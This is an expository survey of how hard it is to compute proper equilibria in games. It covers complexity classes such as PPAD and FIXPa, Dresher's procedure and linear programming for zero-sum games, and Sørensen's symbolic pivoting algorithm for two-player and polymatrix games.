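Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard. If P equals NP, they are easy, and they could be easy even if it doesn't. The main evidence that they are hard is that decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. Cryptography provides further evidence. Several works cited in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) derive the hardness of PPAD from assumptions such as the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states the stronger hypothesis that End of the Line takes exponential time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The October algorithm isn't fast enough to contradict this hypothesis.

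FIXPa appears to be harder than PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis show that an algorithm for every problem in FIXPa would solve the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √*d*₁ + … + √*dₙ* is at most *k* for given whole numbers. Whether that problem is even in NP has been open since the 1970s. Their best upper bound for FIXPa is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

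### The baseline for Nash equilibrium

Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved hardness for three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two. For three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete and that finding a point near one is FIXPa-complete.

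The difference comes from how payoffs depend on probabilities. In a two-player game, the hard part is finding which pure strategies the players use, because linear equations and inequalities then give the probabilities. In a three-player game, the task can remain hard even if we know the game has only one equilibrium and that it is fully mixed. Etessami and Yannakakis show that in such games, just deciding whether a particular strategy's probability is close to 0 or close to 1 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem.

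Finding an almost-equilibrium, by contrast, is PPAD-complete for any number of players, so with three players the complexity class depends on which output is required. Large tolerances make the task easier still. For two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a profile from which no player can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. This is little help with proper equilibria, which don't allow even small gains from deviating.

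### What a refinement inherits

Every game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so finding a proper equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of the other outputs, because a profile within δ of a proper equilibrium is within δ of a Nash equilibrium, and a symbolic proper equilibrium yields an exact one when ε goes to 0. Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, note that every refinement that always exists inherits this hardness. The open question for each refinement is whether it is harder to find than a Nash equilibrium.

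Requiring an equilibrium to have an extra property can make it harder to find. Every game has a Nash equilibrium that maximises the players' total payoff, but finding one is NP-hard even for two players. Megiddo's argument doesn't rule this out, because nobody knows a quick way to check that no other equilibrium has a higher total. Milder requirements can also matter. Most equilibria have an index of +1 or −1, and *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) places the search for one with a positive index in a class that contains PPAD and may be larger. In the problem that defines this class, only the end of a line counts as a solution, not another start.

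It seemed that proper equilibria might be harder to compute than Nash equilibria because, like payoff-maximising equilibria, they are hard to check. We can check a Nash equilibrium just by comparing payoffs, but to check a proper equilibrium we have to decide whether suitable trembles exist. Hansen and Lund proved that this problem is NP-complete for two players, even if the equilibrium is in pure strategies.

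### Must the solutions be checkable?

Because of this result, whether finding a proper equilibrium of a two-player game belongs to PPAD depends on how one defines the class. Many definitions require solutions to be checkable in polynomial time. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, for example, describe PPAD as a subclass of NP. Troels Bjerre Sørensen showed in 2012 that finding a symbolic proper equilibrium is in PPAD, and asked whether finding a proper equilibrium alone is too. The obstacle was that nobody knew how to check one efficiently, and Hansen and Lund's result means that nobody can unless P equals NP. They concluded that the symbolic version is more useful to compute.

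Zhang and colleagues, following a 1988 paper by Johnson and others, deliberately don't require a problem's solutions to be checkable. They count a problem as in PPAD if it reduces to finding a fixed point of a piecewise linear function. Finding a plain proper equilibrium is then immediately in PPAD, since we can find a symbolic one and let ε go to 0. Hansen and Nie also credit Sørensen with placing the problem in PPAD, but they don't mention the symbolic form.

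The two sides agree about the algorithms, and the broader definition seems better for studying how hard it is to find a proper equilibrium. It still excludes NP-hard problems unless NP equals coNP, because the fixed point can serve as the easily checked proof in Megiddo's argument even if the equilibrium can't. The stricter definition matters to someone who receives an equilibrium from a source they don't trust, and who should also ask for the polynomials. The issue doesn't arise for FIXPa, because its definition doesn't require checkable solutions.

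### The results in outline

For each task, the table compares the complexity of proper equilibrium with that of Nash equilibrium. In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player games with the others. In a polytope game, linear constraints describe each player's strategies, so a short description can represent an enormous payoff table. For game trees, "proper" is defined on the payoff table whose strategies are complete plans, except in the row for Ganzfried, who ranks mistakes separately at each decision point. The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and its standard problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

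Miltersen and Sørensen found the first polynomial-time algorithms for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Kristoffer Arnsfelt Hansen proved the ∃ℝ result before his work with Lund.

| Game | Task | Proper | Nash | Source for proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum | find exactly | polynomial time | polynomial time | Miltersen and Sørensen |
| Two players | find symbolically (for Nash, exactly) | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Sørensen |
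| Polymatrix | find symbolically (for Nash, exactly) | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Hansen and Lund |
| Three or more players | find to within δ | FIXPa-complete | FIXPa-complete | Hansen and Lund |
| Two players | check | NP-complete | polynomial time | Hansen and Lund |
| Three or more players | check | ∃ℝ-complete | polynomial time | Hansen |
| Game tree, two players, zero-sum | find exactly | polynomial time | polynomial time | Miltersen and Sørensen |
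| Game tree, two players, zero-sum | find exactly, ranking mistakes at each decision point | polynomial time | polynomial time | Ganzfried |
| Game tree, two players | find exactly | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete | Zhang and colleagues |
| Game tree, three or more players | find to within δ | FIXPa-complete | FIXPa-complete | Zhang and colleagues |
| Polytope game, two players | find exactly | NP-hard | PPAD-complete | Zhang and colleagues |

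## Zero-sum games: a polynomial-time method

The payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game needs only one number per cell, which is the row player's gain and the column player's loss. Each player can find a good strategy without predicting which equilibrium the other will play. This makes both Nash and proper equilibria much easier to compute than in other two-player games.

### Optimal strategies

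Suppose the row player uses the probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Against column *j* the average payoff is $\sum_i x_i a_{ij}$, where $a_{ij}$ is the table entry in row *i* and column *j*. An optimal strategy makes the lowest of these averages as high as possible, which is a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij}\ge v \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\qquad x_i\ge 0$$

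The highest possible *v* is the value of the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the column player has a strategy that holds the row player to this amount. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are optimal, so we can find an equilibrium in polynomial time by solving two linear programs, one per player.

The program rewards only the guarantee, and an optimal strategy may gain nothing when the opponent makes a mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, illustrate this with a variant of matching pennies. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Bob can also tease her by only pretending to hide one:

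| | heads | tails | tease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **guess heads** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **guess tails** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob should always tease, and the value is 0. Alice then gets 0 whatever she does, so all her strategies are optimal, including always guessing heads. But if Bob hides a penny by mistake, always guessing heads wins nothing when the penny is tails up, while guessing at random wins half the time either way.

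Ruling out dominated strategies doesn't help Alice. McKinsey (1950), in *"Best" Strategies*, called a strategy "best" if it is optimal and no other strategy weakly dominates it, and proved that every finite zero-sum game has one. In two-player zero-sum games, these are the strategies that appear in Selten's perfect equilibria, introduced 25 years later. Always guessing heads is "best" in this sense, because no other strategy does better when the penny is heads up.

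### Dresher's procedure

RAND's game theorists also had a stricter rule. Maschler, Potters and Tijs (1992), in *The General Nucleolus and the Reduced Game Property*, trace it to the 1940s and describe its aim as exploiting an opponent's mistakes without giving up one's own guaranteed payoff. Melvin Dresher published it in a 1961 book. For the row player, it works as follows:

1. Find the value *v* and the set of all optimal strategies.
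2. Find the column player's mistakes, which are the columns against which at least one strategy in the set earns more than *v*. In the first round, these are exactly the columns that no optimal strategy of the column player uses.
3. If there are no mistakes, stop and choose any strategy in the set.
4. Otherwise, keep only the strategies in the set that maximise the lowest payoff against the mistakes. That payoff becomes the new *v*.
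5. Return to step 2, looking only at the columns that counted as mistakes in the last round.

In Alice's game, the first round keeps all her strategies and identifies heads and tails as Bob's mistakes. If she guesses heads with probability *x*, she earns *x* against heads and 1 − *x* against tails. The smaller of these payoffs is largest at *x* = 1/2, so she guesses heads or tails with equal probability.

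The procedure leaves a set *D* of strategies for the row player and, when the roles are swapped, a set *D*′ for the column player. Van Damme proved that the proper equilibria are exactly the pairs with one strategy from *D* and one from *D*′. In a zero-sum game we can therefore call a single strategy proper without saying what the opponent plays.

The proof depends on the fact that the column player loses less from a mistake that gains the row player less. Suppose that a strategy *x* survives the earlier rounds but fails the current one, in which the best guarantee is *v*. Then *x* earns less than *v* against some mistake *j*, while a surviving strategy *y* earns at least *v* against every mistake. Properness makes *j* much more likely than any mistake against which *x* earns *v* or more, and *x* could do better than *y* only against those much rarer mistakes. Columns that are not mistakes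 in this round give both strategies the same payoff. So *y* does better than *x* against the column player's trembles, and *x* is not proper.

When no mistakes remain, the surviving strategies all give the same payoff against every column. At least one of them is proper by Myerson's existence theorem, and the rest are too, because replacing one with another doesn't change any payoff.

Dresher's rule doesn't involve trembles, so it gives a reason for playing a proper strategy that doesn't depend on how people make mistakes. However, a player who follows the rule guards against the opponent's mistake that would profit the player least, as if the opponent had chosen it deliberately. A player who knows which mistakes the opponent tends to make can do better. For example, if Bob hides a penny only by accident and always leaves it heads up, Alice should guess heads.

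Cooperative game theory uses the same kind of repeated maximisation to define the nucleolus, a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. The rule makes the largest complaint of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. *The Nucleolus of a Matrix Game and Other Nucleoli* extends the definition to zero-sum payoff tables and shows that it yields Dresher's strategies.

### Why it takes polynomial time

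Dresher and van Damme describe each round of the procedure as listing all the corners of the current set of strategies and making them the rows of a new table. There can be far too many corners to list. Suppose an opponent hides a coin in one of 50 boxes, and the row player has two ways of opening each box, which differ only if the opponent makes some other mistake. Opening each box with probability 1/50 is optimal, however the player divides that probability between the two ways. At a corner, the player uses only one way for each box, so a player with only 100 pure strategies has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

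In 2006, Miltersen and Sørensen removed the need for this list by describing the set with linear constraints. After a round's value is computed, the constraints for that round stay in all later programs, so the row player's strategy must still achieve what earlier rounds guaranteed.

A second linear program in each round finds the mistakes. For every mistake, some strategy in the set earns more than *v* against it, and the average of these strategies is also in the set and earns more than *v* against every mistake. The program searches for such a strategy by maximizing the sum of the gains above *v*, counting at most 1 for each column. It lets the strategy's weights add up to more than 1, so that even a tiny gain can reach the cap. In the solution, every mistake counts 1 and every other column counts 0.

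At least one column stops being a mistake in each round, so there are at most as many rounds as columns. Each round solves two linear programs of about the same size as the one for a Nash equilibrium. Solving a 20-by-20 table for both players takes at most 80 programs.

### Matching pennies on Christmas day

Miltersen and Sørensen's main example, which Zhang and colleagues retell in dollars, adds a gift to matching pennies. One player hides a coin heads up or tails up, and the other wins a dollar by guessing correctly. Before the guess, the hider may also give the guesser a dollar, which the guesser sees and keeps.

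The guesser's plan names a guess to make if there is no gift and another to make after a gift. These are the guesser's winnings:

| If no gift / after a gift | heads, no gift | tails, no gift | heads, gift | tails, gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **heads / heads** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **heads / tails** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **tails / heads** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **tails / tails** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability of guessing heads if there is no gift, and *q* the probability of guessing heads if there is one. The guesser's expected payoffs against the four columns are then *p*, 1 − *p*, 1 + *q* and 2 − *q*.

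In the first round, the last two payoffs are at least 1, so the lowest payoff is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, so the value is 0.5, and any *q* is optimal. The payoffs in the two gift columns are always above 0.5, so those columns are the hider's mistakes.

In the second round, the guesser keeps *p* = 1/2 and chooses *q* to maximise the lower of 1 + *q* and 2 − *q*. The best choice is *q* = 1/2, which guarantees 1.5 dollars after a gift. Always guessing heads guarantees only 1 dollar, because the coin may be tails up. Both gift columns now pay 1.5 dollars, so no mistakes remain and the procedure stops.

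The guesser must therefore guess heads or tails at random, both when there is a gift and when there isn't. The guesser can toss one coin for both cases or a separate coin for each, since only one of the two guesses ever matters. The hider's only optimal strategy is never to give a gift and to hide heads or tails with equal probability.

Always guessing heads after a gift would still be part of a quasi-perfect equilibrium, the refinement in which players allow for the other player's mistakes but not their own later ones. Heads is the better guess if the hider gives a gift by mistake twice as often with heads up as with tails up. Properness rules out these mistake probabilities. Against a player who always guesses heads after a gift, giving one costs the hider 1.5 dollars if the coin is heads up and 0.5 dollars if it is tails up. Mistaken gifts must then be much more common with tails up, so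 the guesser should switch to tails.

This equilibrium is even quasi-proper, because the hider decides whether to give the gift after placing the coin, and only one mistake is possible at each of those decisions. Hansen and Lund's *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) uses linear programming to find quasi-proper equilibria of zero-sum game trees in polynomial time, but quasi-properness alone doesn't guarantee a sensible guess here. The software package Gambit, which used an earlier linear program that guaranteed only a Nash equilibrium, returned the strategy of always guessing heads after a gift.

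### Game trees without the table

Writing out a table works for a tree this small. A player with 20 separate yes-or-no decisions has 40 possible actions but more than a million complete plans, so running Dresher's procedure on the table takes exponential time. In 1994, Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed how to find an optimal strategy without the table. Their linear program has one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, and that variable equals the product of the probabilities of those actions. Researchers have used it on versions of two-player poker with millions of information sets.

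Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, combined this program with Dresher's idea. Their algorithm treats single actions, rather than whole plans, as mistakes. In each round, one program identifies the opponent's mistaken actions and another maximizes the smallest additional loss from any of them. When the rounds end, the opponent's expected loss from any plan is the value of the game plus the additional losses from the mistakes in that plan. In the Christmas game, each gift costs the hider 1 dollar on top of the value of 0.5, so the guesser gets 1.5, as before.

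The algorithm runs in polynomial time because the number of rounds is at most the number of the opponent's actions and the programs are about as large as the tree. It can also take far fewer rounds than the procedure for tables. Suppose the opponent can make ten separate mistakes, which lower their payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. These combine into 1,023 mistaken plans with different total losses. The table procedure takes one round for each plan, while the tree algorithm takes ten rounds in all.

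Like Dresher's procedure, this algorithm finds all the proper strategies, but it works only for zero-sum games. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method for general game trees gives a second polynomial-time algorithm for the zero-sum case.

For game trees with perfect information, in which players see every earlier move, Miltersen and Sørensen use backward induction instead of linear programs. The method starts at the end of the tree and handles each node once, so it takes linear time. Along with the value of each node, which ordinary backward induction records, their version records how much each player would lose from the least harmful mistake still available to them.

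A player with several equally good moves then considers those after which the opponent could still make a mistake, and chooses each with probability proportional to 1/*g*, where *g* is the smallest amount the opponent can lose by a mistake after that move. In their example, player 1 goes up or down, and the outcome is 0 if player 2 replies correctly. If player 2 replies wrongly, player 2 loses 1 after up and 2 after down. Up therefore has weight 1 and down has weight 1/2, so player 1 goes up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3.

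The proper strategy for player 1 is to go up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, even though player 2's mistake after down is worth twice as much to player 1. With these probabilities, player 2 loses an average of 2/3 by planning the wrong reply in either place. Under properness, player 2 makes a mistake much less often if it loses more. If player 1 always went down, player 2 would lose nothing by planning the wrong reply to up, so that mistake would be much more common than the wrong reply to down, and player 1 should go up. If player 2 instead replied wrongly 1% of the time in both places, always going down would earn 0.02 on average and the proper strategy about 0.013.

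The paper compares this to chess experts who vary their openings so that opponents can't prepare for just one. In every proper equilibrium of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the first player opens in the middle square with probability 1/13, less than the 1/9 of an even choice, because the opponent's smallest possible loss from a mistake is larger after that opening than after a typical one.

### Why it fails outside zero-sum games

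Outside zero-sum games, whether a player's strategy is proper generally depends on the other players' strategies. Suppose two friends each choose one of two cafés and get 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either café is a strict equilibrium and therefore proper, but if the friends follow different equilibria, they miss each other. *On the set of proper equilibria of a bimatrix game* (1993) proves that the proper equilibria of a two-player game form a finite number of polytopes, which are sets with flat sides and corners. An algorithm for general games has to find one of these polytopes, whereas a zero-sum game has only one.

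The other difficulty is that the mistake that hurts the opponent less may help the player more. In Mailath's game with columns L, M and R, the row player earns 1, 2 and 0 from T and 1, 0 and 3 from B. Dresher's procedure uses only these payoffs. It treats M and R as the mistakes and recommends playing T with probability 3/5, which gives an expected payoff of 1.2 against either. But if one of these mistakes lowers the column player's payoff less than the other, the row player doesn't mix in the only proper equilibrium, playing T if that mistake is M and B if it is R.

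Searching numerically for an ε-proper equilibrium with a small ε can fail because of rounding. With ten strategies and ε = 0.001, the least likely strategy may have a probability of about 10⁻²⁷. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding an effect of that size to a payoff of 1 leaves the payoff unchanged, even when the effect should break a tie. Dresher's procedure avoids this problem because it never uses ε.

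In 1993, Yoshitsugu Yamamoto proposed a numerical method that follows a path towards a proper equilibrium by solving differential equations. In 2007, Miltersen and Sørensen considered it unclear when the method was guaranteed to reach one. They also knew of no theorem guaranteeing that a two-player game with integer payoffs has a proper equilibrium with rational probabilities, so they could not say what form an exact answer should take. Sørensen solved this in 2012 by keeping ε as a symbol throughout the calculation.

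## Two-player and polymatrix games: a pivoting algorithm

Sørensen's 2012 algorithm finds an exact proper equilibrium of any two-player game by solving Kohlberg and Mertens's game of orderings without listing the orderings. It restricts each player's mixed strategies to the ε-permutahedron and looks for a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game. This equilibrium is ε-proper by the swapping argument given earlier.

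Weights are easier to work with than probabilities. A player with three strategies chooses weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ that are a weighted average of the six reorderings of (1, ε, ε²). The weights add up to 1 + ε + ε², and dividing them by this total gives the probabilities. With only one opponent, skipping this division doesn't change how a player's strategies rank.

### A small description of the ε-permutahedron

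Richard Rado showed in 1952 that one inequality for each group of strategies describes such a set. The weights in a group of *k* strategies must add up to at least the sum of the *k* smallest entries. With three strategies, each weight must be at least ε² and each pair of weights must add up to at least ε + ε². None of these inequalities is redundant, and with *m* strategies there are $2^m-2$ of them, which is more than a million for 20 strategies.

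Goemans (2014), in *Smallest Compact Formulation for the Permutahedron*, gives a much shorter description that uses a few extra variables. It is based on a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparators that each take two numbers and output the smaller and the larger. Goemans feeds the weights into the network, fixes the final outputs at the sorted values, and relaxes each comparator. The two outputs must have the same sum as the two inputs, and the smaller output can't exceed either input. For three strategies, three comparators are enough:

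| Inputs | Outputs (smaller, larger) | Equation | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1, w_2$ | $a, b$ | $a+b=w_1+w_2$ | $a\le w_1,\ a\le w_2$ |
| $b, w_3$ | $c, 1$ | $c+1=b+w_3$ | $c\le b,\ c\le w_3$ |
| $a, c$ | $\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon=a+c$ | $\varepsilon^2\le a,\ \varepsilon^2\le c$ |

The weights lie in the permutahedron exactly when some values of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy all these constraints. If the weights are a reordering of (1, ε, ε²), the comparators can sort them, and since the constraints are linear, averages of reorderings satisfy them too. Conversely, a relaxed comparator can move two numbers further apart but not closer together, so the sum of the smallest one or two numbers never rises as we go through the network. Those sums end at ε² and ε + ε², so they were at least that large at the start, which gives Rado's inequalities.

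For example, let ε = 0.1 and let all three weights be 0.37. A real comparator would output 0.37 twice. The relaxed ones can use *a* = 0.05, *b* = 0.69 and *c* = 0.06, which satisfy every constraint.

A network with *k* comparators needs 2*k* inequalities. With three strategies this saves nothing, because there are six inequalities either way. With 20 strategies, a network that works like bubble sort has 190 comparators, so 380 inequalities replace more than a million. The size of the best networks grows in proportion to *m* log *m*, and Goemans proves that no description can grow more slowly.

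### From best replies to a linear complementarity problem

Hansen and Lund derive the system that the algorithm solves. Put a player's weights and all the extra variables into one list *x* of non-negative numbers, including a slack variable for each inequality to turn it into an equation. The constraints then take the form *Ex* = *e*, where *E* contains only whole numbers and ε appears only in *e*. If *y* is the opponent's list and *A* the payoff matrix, with zeros for the extra variables, a best reply solves the linear program on the left. Its dual is on the right:

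$$\max_x\; x^{\top}Ay \;\text{ subject to } Ex=e,\ x\ge 0 \qquad\qquad \min_p\; e^{\top}p \;\text{ subject to } E^{\top}p\ge Ay$$

The dual variables *p* are prices, one per constraint. By a standard theorem called complementary slackness, permitted choices of *x* and *p* are both optimal exactly when

$$x^{\top}(E^{\top}p-Ay)=0$$

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term must be zero. Each variable in *x* is therefore zero unless its dual constraint holds with equality.

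To treat both players at once, stack their lists into a single *x* and put their payoff matrices into a single *A*, with zeros where a player would face themselves. An equilibrium of the restricted game is then an *x* that is a best reply to itself, so we can replace *y* with *x*. Prices can be negative, so Hansen and Lund write *p* as the difference *p*′ − *p*″ of two non-negative lists. With *z* = (*x*, *p*′, *p*″), the task is to find *z* such that

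$$z\ge 0,\qquad b+Mz\ge 0,\qquad z^{\top}(b+Mz)=0$$

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-A&E^{\top}&-E^{\top}\\-E&0&0\\E&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\e\\-e\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of *b* + *Mz* contains the dual constraints. The other two rows are *e* − *Ex* and *Ex* − *e*, which can both be non-negative only if *Ex* = *e*. A system of this form is a linear complementarity problem, or LCP. Each variable in *z* is paired with an entry of *b* + *Mz*, and at least one of the two must be zero. If we knew which one was zero in each pair, only linear constraints would remain, but *n* pairs allow 2ⁿ combinations.

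In Myerson's three-by-three game, the weights (1, ε, ε²) for both players solve this problem. Against them, the three strategies earn

$$v_1=1-9\varepsilon^2,\qquad v_2=-7\varepsilon^2,\qquad v_3=-9-7\varepsilon-7\varepsilon^2$$

before scaling. Sorting the weights gives *a* = ε, *b* = 1 and *c* = ε². Setting the prices of the three equations to $v_1$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves these slacks and prices for the inequalities:

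| Inequality | Slack | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $a\le w_1$ | 1 − ε | 0 |
| $a\le w_2$ | 0 | $v_1-v_2$ = 1 − 2ε² |
| $c\le b$ | 1 − ε² | 0 |
| $c\le w_3$ | 0 | $v_1-v_3$ = 10 + 7ε − 2ε² |
| $\varepsilon^2\le a$ | ε − ε² | 0 |
| $\varepsilon^2\le c$ | 0 | $v_2-v_3$ = 9 + 7ε |

Every row has a zero, and no entry is negative for small ε. The weights and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive, so their dual constraints must hold with equality, and they do. For $w_2$, for example, the payoff $v_2$ plus the dual value $v_1-v_2$ equals the equation's dual value $v_1$.

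### Lemke's method

Carlton Lemke published a method for solving LCPs in 1965. It adds an extra variable $z_0$ to every entry of *b* + *Mz*. If *z* is zero and $z_0$ is large, no entry is negative and every pair contains a zero, so the only thing wrong is that $z_0$ is positive. The method lowers $z_0$ until some entry reaches zero, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Increase the partner of the variable that has just reached zero.
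2. Adjust the other non-zero variables to keep the equations true, until one of them reaches zero.
3. Stop if that variable is $z_0$. Otherwise return to step 1.

Each round is called a pivot. The two-by-two game with equilibria (top, left) and (bottom, right) is small enough to solve by hand, using a shorter LCP. Suppose both players put weight ε + $z_1$ on their first strategy and ε + $z_2$ on their second. Subtracting the payoffs from 2 turns them into costs, which are 1 if both players use their first strategy and 2 otherwise. Instead of fixing the total weight, we fix the lower of the two strategies' costs at 1. The amounts by which their costs exceed 1, including $z_0$, are

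$$s_1=-1+3\varepsilon+z_1+2z_2+z_0,\qquad s_2=-1+4\varepsilon+2z_1+2z_2+z_0$$

A strategy may have more than its minimum weight only if its cost is the lowest, so at least one of $z_1$ and $s_1$ must be zero, and so must at least one of $z_2$ and $s_2$. As $z_0$ falls, $s_1$ reaches zero first, at $z_0$ = 1 − 3ε, when $s_2$ is still ε. The complementary variable $z_1$ then increases while $s_1$ stays at zero, so $z_0$ equals 1 − 3ε − $z_1$ and reaches zero when $z_1$ is 1 − 3ε. The final weights are 1 − 2ε and ε, and as ε goes to 0 they give (top, left), the proper equilibrium.

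Without ε, $s_1$ and $s_2$ would both reach zero at $z_0$ = 1. If the method then treated $s_2$ as the one that had reached zero, it would increase $z_2$ to 1/2 and stop at (bottom, right).

### Keeping ε as a symbol

Ties like this can cause pivoting to cycle. Standard implementations avoid such ties by adding different powers of an infinitely small ε to the entries of *b* and dropping these terms at the end. In Sørensen's problem, *b* already contains powers of ε from the permutahedron, and Hansen and Lund point out that the same technique can handle these powers during the calculation.

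The program stores 1 − 3ε as the list of coefficients (1, −3). To compare it with 1 − 4ε, the program looks at the first coefficient that differs. Since −3 is greater than −4, 1 − 3ε is larger. The program never gives ε a value, so it avoids the rounding problem of numerical searches. Because *M* doesn't contain ε, a pivot only adds these lists and multiplies them by ordinary fractions, so the powers of ε don't build up. If ties remain, still higher powers of ε can break them.

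When the method stops, every weight is a polynomial in ε with rational coefficients. The polynomials form a symbolic proper equilibrium, and their constant terms are the probabilities of a proper equilibrium. These probabilities are therefore rational, which settles a question Miltersen and Sørensen had left open.

### Why the method always reaches a solution

In step 2, it could happen that no variable ever reaches zero, so that the increasing variable grows forever. This failure is called ray termination. Hansen and Lund rule it out with a theorem that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel had proved for game trees. They first subtract a constant from all payoffs to make them negative, which doesn't change how any player's strategies rank. The argument then runs as follows, for a fixed small ε:

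1. Suppose the variables move forever in a fixed direction, with *x* changing by $\hat x$, the prices by $\hat p$ and $z_0$ by $\hat z_0$. None of the variables in *z* can be shrinking, because it would reach zero. If only $z_0$ grew, the method would be back at its starting point, which can't happen without ties.
2. At least one variable in every pair stays at zero. This requires $-\hat x^{\top}A\hat x$ plus $\hat z_0$ times the total growth of the variables in *z* to be zero. Since payoffs are negative, neither term can be negative, so both are zero and $z_0$ isn't changing.
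3. The entries *e* − *Ex* + $z_0$ and *Ex* − *e* + $z_0$ must both stay non-negative forever, so $E\hat x=0$. The permutahedron is bounded, so this forces $\hat x=0$. Only prices can be growing.
4. The dual constraints must also keep holding, so $E^{\top}\hat p\ge 0$. For any permitted *x*, then, $e^{\top}\hat p=x^{\top}E^{\top}\hat p\ge 0$.
5. The zeros in every pair also require $e^{\top}p-x^{\top}Ax+z_0\sum_i z_i=0$ at every point. By step 4 the first term doesn't fall, and the second is never negative. But $z_0$ is positive and the sum of the variables grows without limit, so the total can't stay at zero.

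The method also never returns to an earlier combination of zero and non-zero variables. Since there are finitely many combinations, it must end at a solution.

### What the PPAD result covers

Lemke's method follows a path like those in the End of the Line problem. Each point on the path is a combination of zero and non-zero variables, the start is known, and the end is a solution. From any point, linear algebra gives the two neighbouring points in polynomial time, and a rule Michael Todd gave in 1976 determines which of them comes next. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows how to obtain the direction from determinants for the closely related Lemke–Howson algorithm. Finding a symbolic proper equilibrium is therefore in PPAD, and it is PPAD-complete because finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard.

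Hansen and Lund extended the result to polymatrix games in 2018. They took an LCP that Joseph Howson devised in 1972 for Nash equilibria of these games and replaced its constraints on the players' strategies with Sørensen's. The matrix *A* now has a block for each pair of players, and multiplying it by *x* adds up each player's payoffs from the separate two-player games. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. In a general three-player game, payoffs contain products of two opponents' probabilities, so no matrix *A* can represent them.

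With several opponents, each player's weights must have the same total, because otherwise an opponent with more strategies would count slightly more. Replacing the largest weight, 1, with 1 − ε − ε² − … makes each total 1. Hansen and Lund use this version in their 2021 work on game trees. It guarantees only 2ε-proper equilibria, but this makes no difference in the limit as ε goes to 0.

The completeness result covers only the proper equilibria that Kohlberg and Mertens's construction yields, and the construction can miss some. It misses one in the earlier three-player game, where T fails if player 2 slips and B fails if player 3 slips. That game is polymatrix because T's payoff depends only on player 2 and B's only on player 3. The algorithm therefore applies to it, but always returns the equilibrium with T and never the one with B.

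Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, prove membership in PPAD for ε-proper equilibria without an LCP. They object that the LCP approach needs a new argument against ray termination for each new problem. They instead use a reusable component for piecewise linear functions that can solve systems of conditional inequalities, such as Myerson's condition that $x_k\le\varepsilon x_\ell$ if strategy *k* earns less than strategy ℓ. The component covers two-player games, polymatrix games and a more general class, but they acknowledge that LCP methods work well in practice.

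### How long pivoting can take

Each pivot takes polynomial time, but there may be exponentially many of them. Savani's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games* constructs two-player games on which the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps even in the best case. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) describes an earlier construction by Walter Morris in which every path of a method related to Lemke's is exponentially long. These results concern Nash equilibria and slightly different paths, but a polynomial bound for Sørensen's algorithm would be surprising, because it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Hansen and Lund chose Howson's formulation partly because another one would have doubled the size of the LCP, and the running time can grow exponentially with that size.

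In zero-sum games the complementarity condition isn't needed. The same constraints lead to a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time even with ε kept as a symbol.

### Searching through rankings

Other exact methods search directly for the right ranking of the strategies. Once we fix ε and the ranking of each player's strategies, including ties, Myerson's conditions become linear inequalities. *On the set of proper equilibria of a bimatrix game* similarly divides the problem into finitely many cases to show that the proper equilibria form polytopes. Trying every case is practical only for small games, since three strategies have 13 possible rankings and ten have about 100 million.

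Belhaiza, Audet and Hansen (2012), in *On proper refinement of Nash equilibria for bimatrix games*, use an optimisation program to choose the ranking. For each pair of strategies *k* and ℓ, a binary variable records whether *k* must be much rarer than ℓ. If the variable is 0, *k*'s payoff must be at least ℓ's, and if it is 1, *k*'s probability must be at most ε times ℓ's. To test a given Nash equilibrium, the program finds the smallest ε for which some ε-proper profile lies within ε of the equilibrium and gives every strategy probability at least σ. The equilibrium is proper exactly when this smallest ε goes to 0 as σ does.

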